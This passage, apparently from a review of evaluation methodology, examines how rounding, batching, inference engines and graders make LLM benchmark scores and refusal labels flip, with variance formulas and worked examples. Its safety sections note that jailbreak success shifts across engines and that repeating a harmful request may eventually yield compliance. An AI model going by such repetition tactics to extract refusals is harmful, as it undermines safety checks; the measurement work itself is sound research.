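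MATH500 offers better evidence. With four runs per configuration, the BF16 spread was larger than the FP32 spread for all four models, at 0.32 to 0.60 points compared with 0.03 to 0.33. (The BF16 scores in the appendix for one of the four, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, are a copy of another model's, so readers cannot check that value.)

But the experiment probably reused the same random seeds. In FP32, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored exactly 11.46% on AIME'24 in all six configurations with 16 runs, and exactly 11.25% in all six with 64 runs. Independent draws would almost never agree so well. Two configurations with the same seed receive the same random numbers, so they pick different tokens only when rounding moves the boundary between two tokens past one of those numbers. This hardly ever happens in FP32, so the configurations produce the same answers. In BF16 it happens often enough that the answers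 diverge, and after that each configuration is in effect sampling independently.

On this reading, the BF16 spread is ordinary sampling noise, and the FP32 spread is small because the shared seeds hide that noise. On MATH500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's six FP32 scores were between 83.65% and 83.95%, but its BF16 scores averaged 84.8%. If all six FP32 configurations repeated nearly the same answers, their close agreement is weak evidence that they are near the model's expected score.

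In FP32, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 5.00%, 5.42% and 3.75% on AIME'24 with batches of 8, 16 and 32, whether it ran on two GPUs or four. If rounding had caused these differences, the scores should also have changed with the number of GPUs. More likely, changing the batch size also changed the random numbers used to sample each answer.

The experiment shows that in a 16-bit format, fixing the seed is not enough to reproduce a sampled score on another configuration, but not that BF16 averages are less accurate or need more runs. Testing this would require using new seeds for every configuration and checking whether the spread exceeds the sampling noise.

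### Large gaps usually have another cause

Switching the inference engine, the software that loads a model and generates its text, can change scores much more than switching the GPU. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on five engines and a reference implementation. All runs used the same GPU, number format (FP16) and prompts, with greedy decoding and a batch size of one. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% with the reference implementation and 61.9% with the Ollama engine.

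Rounding could not have caused a gap of 16.6 points. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so even if the model answered them all afresh, its score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.9 points, again with p(1 − p) averaging 0.1. Pape and colleagues found two hidden defaults in Ollama, which added an extra start token to the prompt and penalised the model for repeating words. Removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7.

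Perturbed runs would help an evaluator spot such problems, just as the fMRIPrep test separated the effects of new methods from those of new rounding. If scores differ far more between two platforms than among the perturbed runs, the evaluator should look for a difference in the prompt or the settings.

After removing the hidden defaults, Pape and colleagues still found smaller numerical effects. The clearest example arises when two tokens have exactly the same logit. PyTorch always picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, while the engine LMDeploy picks whichever its parallel search happens to return. Making LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, by 3.5 points. Turning off prefix caching, which reuses earlier calculations when prompts begin the same way, raised the score by 3.5 points in Ollama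 and lowered it by 0.5 in llama.cpp.

None of these optimisations moved scores consistently up or down. A change of 3.5 points is seven of the 198 questions, and two independent sets of answers would typically differ by about three points anyway. Changes of this size can still reverse a close ranking. Qwen3 4B beat DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GPQA 35.9% to 33.3% with the reference implementation, but lost 35.4% to 35.9% with LMDeploy.

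### Larger models

There is less evidence on larger models, and it points to small effects. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested models with up to 480 billion parameters on NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI300X. The work comes from Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses. The models answered questions about a set of documents, with eight runs per configuration. At temperature zero, the overall accuracy of seven models differed between the two GPUs by 0.24 to 0.94 points. Five scored higher on the MI300X and two on the H200, so neither GPU showed a general advantage.

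The effect may be larger on other tests. In this task, the models read long documents but wrote little, so each answer had few tokens that could change.

The rate at which models invented facts varied more, by up to 2.6 points. Roig attributes this to noise between runs, because the rate for Qwen3 235B was 24.0% on one H200 server and 21.6% on another. That comparison rules out the GPU type as the only explanation. However, averaging over eight runs should remove much of the noise, so a fixed difference between the two servers is also possible.

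An eighth model, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 2 to 3 points higher on the H200 when the documents were about 32,000 tokens long. The two platforms ran versions of vLLM about two months apart, and Roig suspects this software difference caused the gap, which would make it a platform shift.

### Coding agents

Agents produce much longer text than a model answering a single question, so they have more chances to diverge. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran every combination of three models, two scaffolds (the programs that let a model run commands and edit files) and two temperature settings ten times each.

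At temperature zero, the standard deviation of the score was between 1.0 and 1.8 points. Qwen3-32B with one of the scaffolds solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems, depending on the run. The standard deviation was no smaller at temperature zero than at the model's usual temperature in any of the six combinations of model and scaffold. The same was true of the reasoning models on AIME'24. Once nearly every attempt diverges, the score varies about as much as it would if the model sampled its tokens at random. Independent attempts at 500 problems would give a standard deviation of 1.4 points if p(1 − p) averages 0.1, where p is the probability of solving a given problem.

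The temperature-zero spread is not purely numerical, partly because the commands an agent runs can return different output or take different amounts of time. Also, one of the three models, Devstral-2, ran on its developer Mistral's servers, where the researchers could neither see nor control the hardware and software. The other two ran on the researchers' A100s, but the study did not use batch-invariant kernels or FP32 as a control.

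Rounding probably starts many of the divergences. For the two models on the researchers' own GPUs, the median first difference at temperature zero came at token 32 or 56 with one of the scaffolds, usually before the agent had run anything. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens. The first then planned to "search for" a piece of code, and the second to "check" it. Their first commands differed as a result, and only the second run solved the problem.

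Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs an evaluator needs to detect a real improvement four times out of five at the 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. The calculation assumes normally distributed scores, and a normality test found no clear departure in 11 of the 12 groups. That result also supports using Sohier and colleagues' normal formula for the overall scores of perturbed runs, although with ten runs per group the test would detect only large departures.

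To separate the effects of rounding from those of the environment, researchers could replay the recorded commands of one attempt several times and check whether the outputs change. They could then repeat the evaluation with a batch-invariant server, so any remaining spread would have to come from the environment.

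## How often do refusals and other safety labels flip?

Capability tests usually grade the end of an answer, such as a number or a working program, while refusal tests grade whether the model refuses, which is normally settled at the start. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites earlier work showing that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. A rounding difference at token 200 may therefore change the wording of a refusal but will seldom turn it into compliance.

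This suggests that refusals flip much less often than the wording changes. When a model moved to another GPU in BF16, each token had about a 0.3% chance of changing. If the first five tokens determine whether the model refuses, rounding could affect about 1.5% of decisions in BF16 and about 0.2% in FP16, where the errors are an eighth as large. These estimates are rough, because models are probably more certain than usual when they refuse a plainly harmful request.

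### Changing the batch size

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports four linked studies of how often safety labels flip. The first ran three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters in FP16 at temperature zero and compared their answers across batch sizes from 1 to 32. The safety prompts were harmful instructions, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and questions that test for social bias. Questions on knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness served as a control, since batching might change all kinds of answers equally often.

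Under an automatic scorer, 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of capability labels flipped. Kadadekar read 63 answers whose labels had flipped and found that the model's behaviour had changed in only 17. Most of the others were scoring errors, for example when the model refused both times in different words. The corrected safety rate is about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected capability rate, so scoring errors may account for most of the original difference between the two.

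The correction relies on one reviewer, Kadadekar, who read only the answers whose labels changed. It can therefore remove false flips but cannot find real ones that the scorer missed.

A larger study of 15 models, with 127,224 records, found that safety labels did not generally flip more often than capability labels. They flipped 0.94 times as often. The safety flip rate ranged from 0.00% to 2.39% across models, and the type of safety training did not predict it. These rates come from automatic scoring without manual review. If only 27% of the flips were real, as in the first study, the highest rate would be about 0.65%.

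The best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was how often its text changed at all, with a correlation of 0.909. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a scorer that matches fixed patterns can change its label only if the text changes. Evaluators can still use it by comparing two sets of texts, without grading them, and then looking more closely at the models whose text changes most.

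To test whether rounding caused the flips, Kadadekar reran 55 items whose labels had changed in the first study. With the standard version of vLLM on an H100, 22 labels flipped. With batch-invariant kernels, which give a request the same result in any batch, no label flipped and no text changed. This is strong evidence that batch-dependent rounding caused the 22 flips.

However, only 15 of the 55 items flipped in the same direction as before, so a list of unstable items from one platform may be a poor guide to another. Batch-invariant kernels do not remove differences between GPUs, but *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* rechecked nine of its main findings on a second GPU, and all nine stayed the same.

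### Towards refusal or away from it?

In the 15-model study, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. By contrast, 28 of the 31 flips with a clear direction in Kadadekar's remaining study were towards unsafe answers. That study kept the batch size at 8 and varied the other requests in the batch, over 14,250 records. It found no overall effect on safety, but it could only have detected a change of 4.7 percentage points or more.

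Either imbalance would be extremely unlikely if each flip were an independent coin toss, but the flips are probably not independent, because Kadadekar compared one baseline run with several others. If a model happens to refuse a borderline prompt when it is run alone but complies in every larger batch, that one prompt adds five flips in the same direction. Similarly, the 31 flips come from three conditions, and if those used the same prompts, the flips may represent only about ten different prompts.

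The study also confirmed that the server had processed the requests together in only 22.1% of cases. Cankaya's finding that the text of neighbouring requests has no effect suggests these flips came from changes in the number of requests processed at once. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that batching makes models safer or less safe.

### Why does another study report 7.8%?

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, reports that 7.8% of harmful prompts got inconsistent labels at temperature zero, which is about fifty times Kadadekar's corrected rate. The two studies measured different things:

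| | Kadadekar's first study | Larsen at temperature zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 3, with 1 to 3 billion parameters | 4, with 7 to 12 billion parameters |
| Change between runs | Batch size | None intended, apart from a seed that greedy decoding ignores |
| Labels | Automatic, then one reviewer | Refuse, partly comply or comply, from a language model |
| Definition of a flip | Two conditions get different labels | Any of five runs gets a different label |
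| Flip rate | 0.51%, or about 0.16% after review | 7.8% |

About half of Larsen's figure comes from counting a prompt as flipped if any of its five runs disagree, since five runs have more chances to disagree than two. Larsen also reports that, on average, 97.7% of runs matched the most common label for their prompt. The other 2.3% amount to 11.5 runs per 100 prompts, spread over 7.8 prompts. About 4.1 prompts therefore had one run that differed from the most common label, and 3.7 had two. One differing run makes 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, and two make 6 disagree, so two randomly chosen runs would disagree on about 4% of prompts.

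Using three labels (compliance, partial compliance and refusal) instead of two produces more flips. Across all the temperatures Larsen tested, 24.9% of prompts got inconsistent labels. Counting partial compliance as compliance reduced this to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal reduced it to 11.4%. If the same proportions hold at temperature zero, using two labels would reduce the 4% there to between 2% and 3%.

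Some of the remaining flips came from the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at a temperature of 1. Larsen checked this with prompts that had received five identical replies, so any disagreement between their labels must have come from the grader. The grader gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154, or 5.8%, for Qwen 2.5 7B. If the grader was equally inconsistent on Qwen's other prompts, it would account for about 51 of Qwen's 81 flips.

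The prompts matter too. In a breakdown by topic that included higher temperatures, 89% of the 112 requests for copyrighted text had unstable labels, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. Number format may also have contributed. Larsen does not report the format, but developers distribute these four models in BF16, which vLLM uses unless the user chooses another format. So the rounding errors were probably eight times as large as in Kadadekar's FP16 runs.

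After these adjustments, Larsen's rate is close to the top of the range in Kadadekar's 15-model study. For small models at temperature zero, a reasonable estimate is that 0% to 3% of safety labels flip between two runs. Neither study tested a large model.

### How far can flips move a score?

A score cannot change by more than the share of items that flip. Suppose that between two runs of an N-item test, a items change from comply to refuse and b items change from refuse to comply. The refusal rate changes by (a − b)/N, and the share of items that flip is (a + b)/N. Since a and b cannot be negative,

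|a − b|/N ≤ (a + b)/N.

The two sides are equal only if every flip goes the same way.

The highest flip rate among the 15 models was 2.39%, which would be about 12 flips on a 500-item refusal test. Those flips could change the refusal rate by at most 2.4 points, if they all went the same way. If they split two to one, as they did in the 15-model study, the refusal count would change by 4 items, or 0.8 points. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, the standard deviation of the change would be 0.7 points.

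At Kadadekar's corrected rate of 0.16%, 500 items have an average of 0.8 flips. If the flips are independent, 45% of comparisons have none and about 5% have three or more. The bound uses the actual number of flips between the two runs rather than the average rate, so three flips could move the score by 0.6 points.

Kaya's experiments show how much flips can cancel out. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights in fewer bits, which is a much coarser change than rounding in the arithmetic. Kaya compared three chat models with their 8-bit copies on 562 harmful requests, supplying the first eight tokens of a compliant reply for each. The labels changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts, but the rate of harmful replies moved by only 0.7, 1.2 and 1.2 percentage points. Flips in random directions would typically move it by 1.3, 1.3 and 0.7 points.

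With 4-bit weights, most of Llama-3.2-3B's label flips were from compliance to non-compliance. On 400 jailbreak prompts, 54 labels flipped that way and 13 flipped the other way. The compliance rate fell by 10.3 percentage points, compared with the 16.8 it would have fallen if all 67 flips had been toward non-compliance.

Kaya then replaced the real 4-bit errors with random errors of the same size. Over six versions, the average change was only −1.1 points, and Kaya concludes that the drop depended on the specific rounding errors. For Monte-Carlo arithmetic, the spread matters more than the average, and the six versions ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. An evaluator could have learned from the random errors that a shift of several points was possible, but not its direction. The real drop was still about twice the standard deviation.

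A flip rate also applies only to the kind of change used to measure it. Pape and colleagues found that switching the inference engine changed the success rate of jailbreaks against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by 8.9 points, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted them consistently across engines. A flip rate measured by changing the batch size would not have given an upper limit for that shift, which may come partly from hidden defaults they found in some engines.

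### Graders that change their minds

A grader causes a flip when it changes its label in response to harmless rewording, as Kadadekar's scorer did, or when it gives different labels to identical text. A grader that makes the same mistake in both runs does not cause a flip.

Rewording a reply can easily flip its label when the grader has a high error rate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compared its group of language-model graders with human labels. The graders passed 16.4% of the violating replies and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If their errors were independent across two differently worded replies that both break the rules, the two replies would get different labels 2 × 0.164 × 0.836 = 27% of the time. The true rate is probably much lower, because similar replies tend to get the same wrong label.

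These error rates also depend on the replies being graded. In the full benchmark, the graders flagged 18.65% of replies to jailbreaks, which would be impossible if they had flagged 37.9% of the safe replies there.

Language-model graders also have numerical noise. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked five models to judge whether an AI agent had followed a written safety policy. They ran each judgement three times at temperature zero. Two runs disagreed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. The much larger GPT-5.6-sol was hardly more consistent, at 6.3%. Many of the cases were deliberately ambiguous, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Even so, a grader with a 6.8% flip rate would hide most of the effects Kadadekar measured.

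*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a similar range for two OpenAI models that chose the better of two answers. At temperature zero, 2.8% of one model's verdicts and 7.9% of the other's differed from that model's usual verdict on the same question. Rounding may not explain all of these differences, because the main experiment shuffled the order of the answers and one model clearly favoured whichever came first.

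Small changes to the grading instructions can matter as much as rounding. When Weng and colleagues moved the exceptions in a policy to the beginning without changing its meaning, up to 9.1% of verdicts flipped, on top of the normal disagreement between runs. Two laboratories comparing refusal rates therefore need to use the same grading prompt as well as the same grader.

Even a consistent grader can get the size of a shift wrong. When Kaya supplied the start of a compliant reply, 4-bit weights raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies by 6.2 points according to the automatic grader, but by 19.4 points according to Kaya's own labels, with a wide margin of error. The two sets of labels differed mostly on replies that the 128-token limit had cut off just as the model began to comply.

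Evaluators who use Monte-Carlo arithmetic should therefore perturb only the model under test, not the grader. They can save the replies and grade each one twice to measure the grader's own flip rate. A person can then read the pairs of replies with different labels, plus a sample of pairs with the same label to catch flips that the grader missed.

### When one flip matters

A single flip can change a result when the pass mark is very strict. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that has five grades. The highest, "Excellent", allows at most 0.1% of replies to violate the rules, or 12 replies on the official test of 12,000 prompts. The benchmark also grades each of 12 types of hazard separately on 1,000 prompts, where "Excellent" allows only one violating reply. At a flip rate of 0.16%, an average of 1.6 labels per hazard would change from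 run to run.

When the benchmark came out, no model was close to this grade, and a model close to it would probably have fewer borderline replies than Kadadekar's small models. Grader error was also a bigger problem, and *AILuminate* names it as the largest source of uncertainty its developers had observed.

The newer jailbreak benchmark uses the same 0.1% limit. Its baseline test has 264 prompts, so one violating reply makes the violation rate 0.38%, which is too high for the top grade. If a model gives a violating reply to just one of the prompts, and does so in half of its runs, its grade depends on which run the evaluator reports.

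Rare flips also matter when a single failure is serious. If a model gives usable instructions for a weapon on one item out of 500, its refusal rate falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but the evaluator can no longer report that it always refused. A user can send the same request repeatedly, and it may be processed in a different batch each time. If the model complies in 1% of batches, independently each time, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%.

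Rounding adds little to this risk if the service samples tokens at random. Larsen looked at cases where a model had complied with a prompt at least once in 20 runs at various temperatures. In the median case, a user would need two attempts on average to get a compliant reply.

For the most dangerous items, an evaluator can concentrate the perturbed runs on refusals with small margins in the first few tokens, where a flip is most likely. Running an item 299 times can show that its flip probability is below 1%. Doing this for 20 items takes 5,980 replies, about as many as running a 500-item test twelve times.

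## How much of a gap between two models can numerical noise explain?

Suppose one model scores 72% on a 500-item test and another scores 70%. We can't tell from these two scores alone how much of the 2-point gap comes from rounding. Rounding may have added 0.7 points to an underlying difference of 1.3, or subtracted 0.7 points from an underlying difference of 2.7. The rounding error could even be larger than the gap.

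Perturbed runs make it possible to estimate three other quantities:

- the spread of the gap, as a standard deviation over pairs of perturbed runs
- the chance that the gap changes sign, so that the other model comes out ahead
- the share of the gap's total variance that comes from rounding

The share of variance caused by rounding is the closest substitute for the share of the gap caused by rounding, but it describes many hypothetical repetitions of the comparison rather than this one. If rounding causes 12% of the variance, that does not mean it caused 12% of the 2-point gap. The Numerical-Population Variability Ratio that Chatelain announced for brain imaging has the same limit, because it also compares two spreads rather than dividing a single result into parts.

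### Three sources of variance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of possible questions. The grade on question i is then sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ. Here xᵢ is the average grade the model would get over many attempts at that question, and εᵢ is the deviation of one attempt from that average. The law of total variance says that the variance of a quantity equals the variance of its group averages plus the average variance within the groups. With each question as a group, the variance of a score on N questions is

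Var(score) = (Var(x) + average of σᵢ²) / N,

where σᵢ² is the variance between attempts at question i. Var(x) produces question noise. A model that always passes easy questions and always fails hard ones has no variance between attempts, but its score still depends on how many easy questions the test happens to contain.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the same split. Both put everything that varies between attempts into one term, so any effect of rounding is mixed with the effect of random sampling. Applying the law again, with the question fixed, separates the two. Let A be the grade, x the question, r the random seed for choosing tokens and δ the rounding errors. Then

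Var(A) = Var[E(A | x)] + E[Var(E(A | x, r) | x)] + E[Var(A | x, r)].

E means an average, and the vertical bar means "with these held fixed". The terms are, in order:

- question noise, from differences in the average grade between questions
- sampling noise, from differences between seeds after averaging over rounding errors
- numerical noise, which remains when the question and the seed are both fixed and only δ varies

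The order of the last two steps changes how much of the variance counts as numerical noise. Suppose a model passes an item half the time, and any change in the seed or the rounding leads to an entirely new answer. The variance of the item's grade is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With the seed fixed, new rounding errors still produce passes and fails equally often, so the formula counts the whole 0.25 as numerical noise. An evaluator could just as well fix the rounding errors first and then vary the seed, which would count the whole 0.25 as sampling noise.

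Both splits are correct, but they suit different situations. Fixing the seed suits an evaluator who wants to know whether someone else could reproduce a result with the same seed, or who uses greedy decoding and so has no seed to vary. An evaluator who draws new seeds for every run should first hold the rounding errors fixed, then count only the noise that rounding adds to the noise from the seeds.

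*From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) makes a similar three-part split for other sources of variation, namely languages, questions and seeds. It tested four models on reading questions in several languages, sampling five answers to each question and scoring their word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100. Within a language, the choice of questions caused an average standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.2 points, depending on the model, and the choice of seed caused 0.4 to 0.8. Differences between languages were much larger, at 5 to 12 points. An error bar that covers only the seeds or only the questions is therefore too short. The study did not measure rounding separately, so its seed term would include any numerical noise.

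### Comparing two models on the same questions

Much of the question noise cancels when both models answer the same questions, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. The variance of the difference between their grades is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and the covariance is positive when the models tend to pass the same items. With pass-or-fail grades, an evaluator can get the standard error by counting. If the models disagree on D items and the gap is small, the standard error of the gap is about √D/N. Items that both models pass or both fail add nothing to it.

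Wang, a researcher at Meta, calculated this paired error for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests. It was usually close to the error of a single model's score:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1 − p)/N),

where p is the model's accuracy. Without pairing, the error of the gap would be √2 times as large.

The rule follows from a simple model of question difficulty. Suppose two models have the same chance u of passing a given question, and u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution over the questions, so that u is near 0 or 1 for most of them. Each grade has variance u(1 − u), so the difference between the two models' grades has variance 2u(1 − u), which averages to p(1 − p) over the distribution. Wang found that this distribution fitted real pass rates well. The rule also held in tests at low temperature, except when the models wrote out their reasoning, so an evaluator who uses greedy decoding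 with long answers should count the disagreements instead.

The rule also fits less well on multiple-choice tests when models score close to chance. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and nobody has checked the rule on refusal rates.

Wang also found that in paired comparisons, variation between attempts usually causes more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from repeated attempts. Averaging several answers to each question can therefore help a great deal. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, which has 164 problems, and two models near 50%:

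| Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance at the 5% level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaired, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Paired, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Rerunning a test cannot reveal question noise. In another of Wang's examples, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions without randomness. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and every rerun gives the same gap. But if each model would pass half of all such questions, a different set of 100 would typically move its score by 5 points, so the 2-point gap doesn't show that the second model is better. According to Wang, the developers of Terminal-Bench, a test with fewer than 100 command-line tasks, overlooked this when they based their confidence intervals only on variation between runs.

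If the gap between two models stays at 2 points in every perturbed run, rounding does not affect it, but the gap could still disappear on another set of questions.

Switching to greedy decoding does not avoid the problem. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, using the example of true-or-false questions that a model answers in one token. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The choice of questions then contributes 1/12 to the variance per question, and sampling contributes 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly if that chance was above one half and always incorrectly if it was below. This removes the sampling variance but triples the question variance to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and averaging over repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

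Question noise is larger when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error of a model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. An evaluator who ignores such groups will underestimate the question noise and so overestimate the share of variance that comes from rounding.

### A procedure for measuring the numerical part

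The procedure below is a proposal that combines separate work. Brain-imaging researchers tested the perturbations, and Miller and Wang developed the statistics for language models.

1. Run each model twice without perturbation, with the same seed and the same batches, and check that the results match.
2. Perturb both models in the same way, for example by randomly rounding each layer's output, and run each of them several times with a different noise seed.
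3. If the test samples tokens at random, repeat every perturbed run with several token seeds.
4. Save the grade of every item in every run, as well as the overall scores.
5. Calculate the numerical variance of each model's score from the item grades, and add the two variances to get that of the gap.
6. Compare the result with the paired standard error, which also includes question noise.

The unperturbed check in step 1 shows whether something other than the added noise makes the runs differ. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) reports such a check on LLaDA-1.5, a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text in several passes instead of writing it token by token. Ten launches with the same seed gave identical results on HumanEval and on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects. When only the seed changed, the HumanEval results stayed the same, but about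 12% of the PIQA answers differed between launches. Because the seed's effect can vary this much between tests, the evaluator has to measure it on the test in question.

Both models need perturbed runs because their sensitivity to numerical noise can differ widely. At temperature zero, Larsen got identical text in all five runs for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

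**Greedy decoding.** If item i passes in a share pᵢ of the perturbed runs, and the errors on different items are independent, the numerical variance of the score is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N².

An item that always passes or always fails adds nothing to the variance, because its pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0. With R perturbed runs, the evaluator estimates pᵢ as the share of runs in which item i passes, then multiplies the sum by R/(R − 1) because a small number of runs tends to understate the variance. With only two runs, if F labels flip between them, the estimated standard deviation of the score is √(F/2)/N.

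An evaluator could instead calculate the standard deviation directly from the overall scores, but that estimate is much less precise. Wang simulated five runs of a 100-item test in which each item had a 50% chance of passing. The variance estimated from the five overall scores was about 500 times as variable as the one estimated from the item grades. The item grades give a more precise estimate because they provide 100 separate comparisons of five grades, rather than a single comparison of five scores.

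**Random sampling.** Here the evaluator wants to know whether rounding changes an item's chance of passing. For each noise seed, they run the item with K token seeds and average the grades. These averages differ between noise seeds partly because K is small, so the evaluator has to subtract the sampling variance left in them:

numerical variance = variance of the averages − (variance between token seeds)/K.

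Suppose an item passes half the time however the computer rounds, and each average covers K = 4 runs. The averages still have a variance of 0.25/4 = 0.0625. An evaluator who doesn't subtract this variance would wrongly attribute it to rounding.

Wang uses the same correction to estimate question noise. On MATH500 with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate of the paired question noise was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions does not reduce this error, because it has the same direction on every question.

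### Do items flip independently?

The formula for the numerical variance can be wrong if items tend to flip together. Random perturbations are independent across items because the program draws new errors for each one. But a real hardware change applies the same arithmetic to every item, so it can cause a platform shift.

Published results on coding agents allow a rough check of the formula, although they come from runs with random sampling rather than perturbed rounding. On 500 problems, Bjarnason and colleagues report how many problems each agent solved on average, in at least one of five attempts, and in all five. Those three figures are enough to fit a Beta distribution to the success rates of individual problems and so to predict the spread of the overall score:

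| Agent | Average | At least one of five | All five | Predicted spread | Measured spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | about 1.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | about 1.1 points | 1.1 points |

The predictions assume that problems are independent, and they agree with the measurements to within the uncertainty of ten runs.

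An evaluator can do the same check on perturbed runs by comparing the spread of the overall scores with the spread the item formula predicts. With 30 runs, a spread more than about 20% above that value would be evidence that items flip together.

The repeats also have to cover the whole evaluation. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) describes eight runs of an evolutionary search that relies on a language model from an outside provider. All eight used the same starting samples and the same random seed for the search, but the number of solved tasks ranged from 58 to 64 out of 120. The score changed between runs on 23 tasks. Independent changes could account for the spread in the totals, since 23 coin tosses have a standard deviation of 2.4 and the measured one was 1.9. But repeating the search within a run and averaging the results removed only part of the noise, because all the repeats in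 a run shared an offset of about 1.6 tasks that only new runs could reveal.

### A 2-point gap, worked through

Suppose the two models that scored 72% and 70% on 500 items both used greedy decoding. In every perturbed run, model A passes the same 348 items and model B passes the same 338. Each model also has 25 unstable items, each of which it passes in half of its perturbed runs. In the ordinary run, each model happened to pass 12 of its unstable items, which gives scores of 360 and 350.

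The numerical variance of each score is

25 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 500² = 0.000025.

The variance of each model's score is 0.000025, so the standard deviation is 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points. The two models' errors are independent, so the standard deviation of the gap between their scores is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 points.

Under these assumptions, two runs of the same model would differ on 12.5 labels on average, or 2.5% of the test. The assumptions are realistic for small models. Du and colleagues found nearly the same rate when they switched a small model between BF16 and FP16 on HumanEval.

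Rounding seldom reverses this gap. Model A is ahead by 10 items on average, so model B overtakes it only when rounding on the unstable items shifts the difference by more than 10 items in B's favor. This happens in about 0.13% of pairs of runs, and the models tie in another 0.2%.

Rounding is unlikely to have created the gap. If the two models had the same expected score and 25 unstable items each, their scores would differ by 2 points or more in about 0.7% of pairs of runs.

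The result looks much less certain once the choice of questions comes in. With an accuracy of 70%, Wang's rule gives a total standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.05 points. The variances divide as follows:

| Source | Standard deviation of the gap | Share of the variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounding | 0.71 points | 12% |
| Choice of questions | 1.92 points | 88% |
| Total | 2.05 points | 100% |

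The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to +6 points. Two equally good models would differ by at least 2 points on about a third of such tests. Numerical noise is unlikely to explain the 2-point lead on these 500 questions, but the lead may well not hold on 500 others. Removing all the numerical noise would reduce the standard error only from 2.05 to 1.92 points.

Rounding matters more when the two models are close relatives, such as two versions of the same model. Wang's rule implies that the models in the example disagree on about 105 of the 500 items. If they disagreed on only 40, the standard error of the gap would be √40/500, or 1.26 points. The numerical noise would still be 0.71 points, so it would account for 31% of the gap's variance.

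An evaluator can estimate this share from two perturbed runs of each model. If F_A and F_B are the numbers of labels that flip for each model, and D is the number of items on which the models disagree, then

share of variance from rounding ≈ (F_A + F_B) / 2D.

In the example, this is (12.5 + 12.5)/(2 × 105), or 12%. The formula holds only if the gap is small and the errors are independent. Its result is also uncertain because the flip counts vary by chance from one pair of runs to the next.

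If a language model grades the answers, D and the flip counts also include the grader's own inconsistency.

### Why rounding adds little when seeds are new

In the greedy example, only rounding varied between runs. If the evaluator samples tokens with new seeds in each run, the grades vary even without rounding differences, and rounding mostly changes which random answer the model gives.

Suppose rounding moves an item's chance of passing, p, to 48% in half of the perturbed runs and to 52% in the other half. The sampling variance, which is the average of p(1 − p), is 0.2496, and the variance of p itself is 0.0004. They add up to 0.25, the variance of an item that always has a 50% chance of passing. The totals match because the variance of a pass-or-fail grade depends only on its average. Rounding therefore cannot make a sampled grade more variable unless it changes the average chance of passing.

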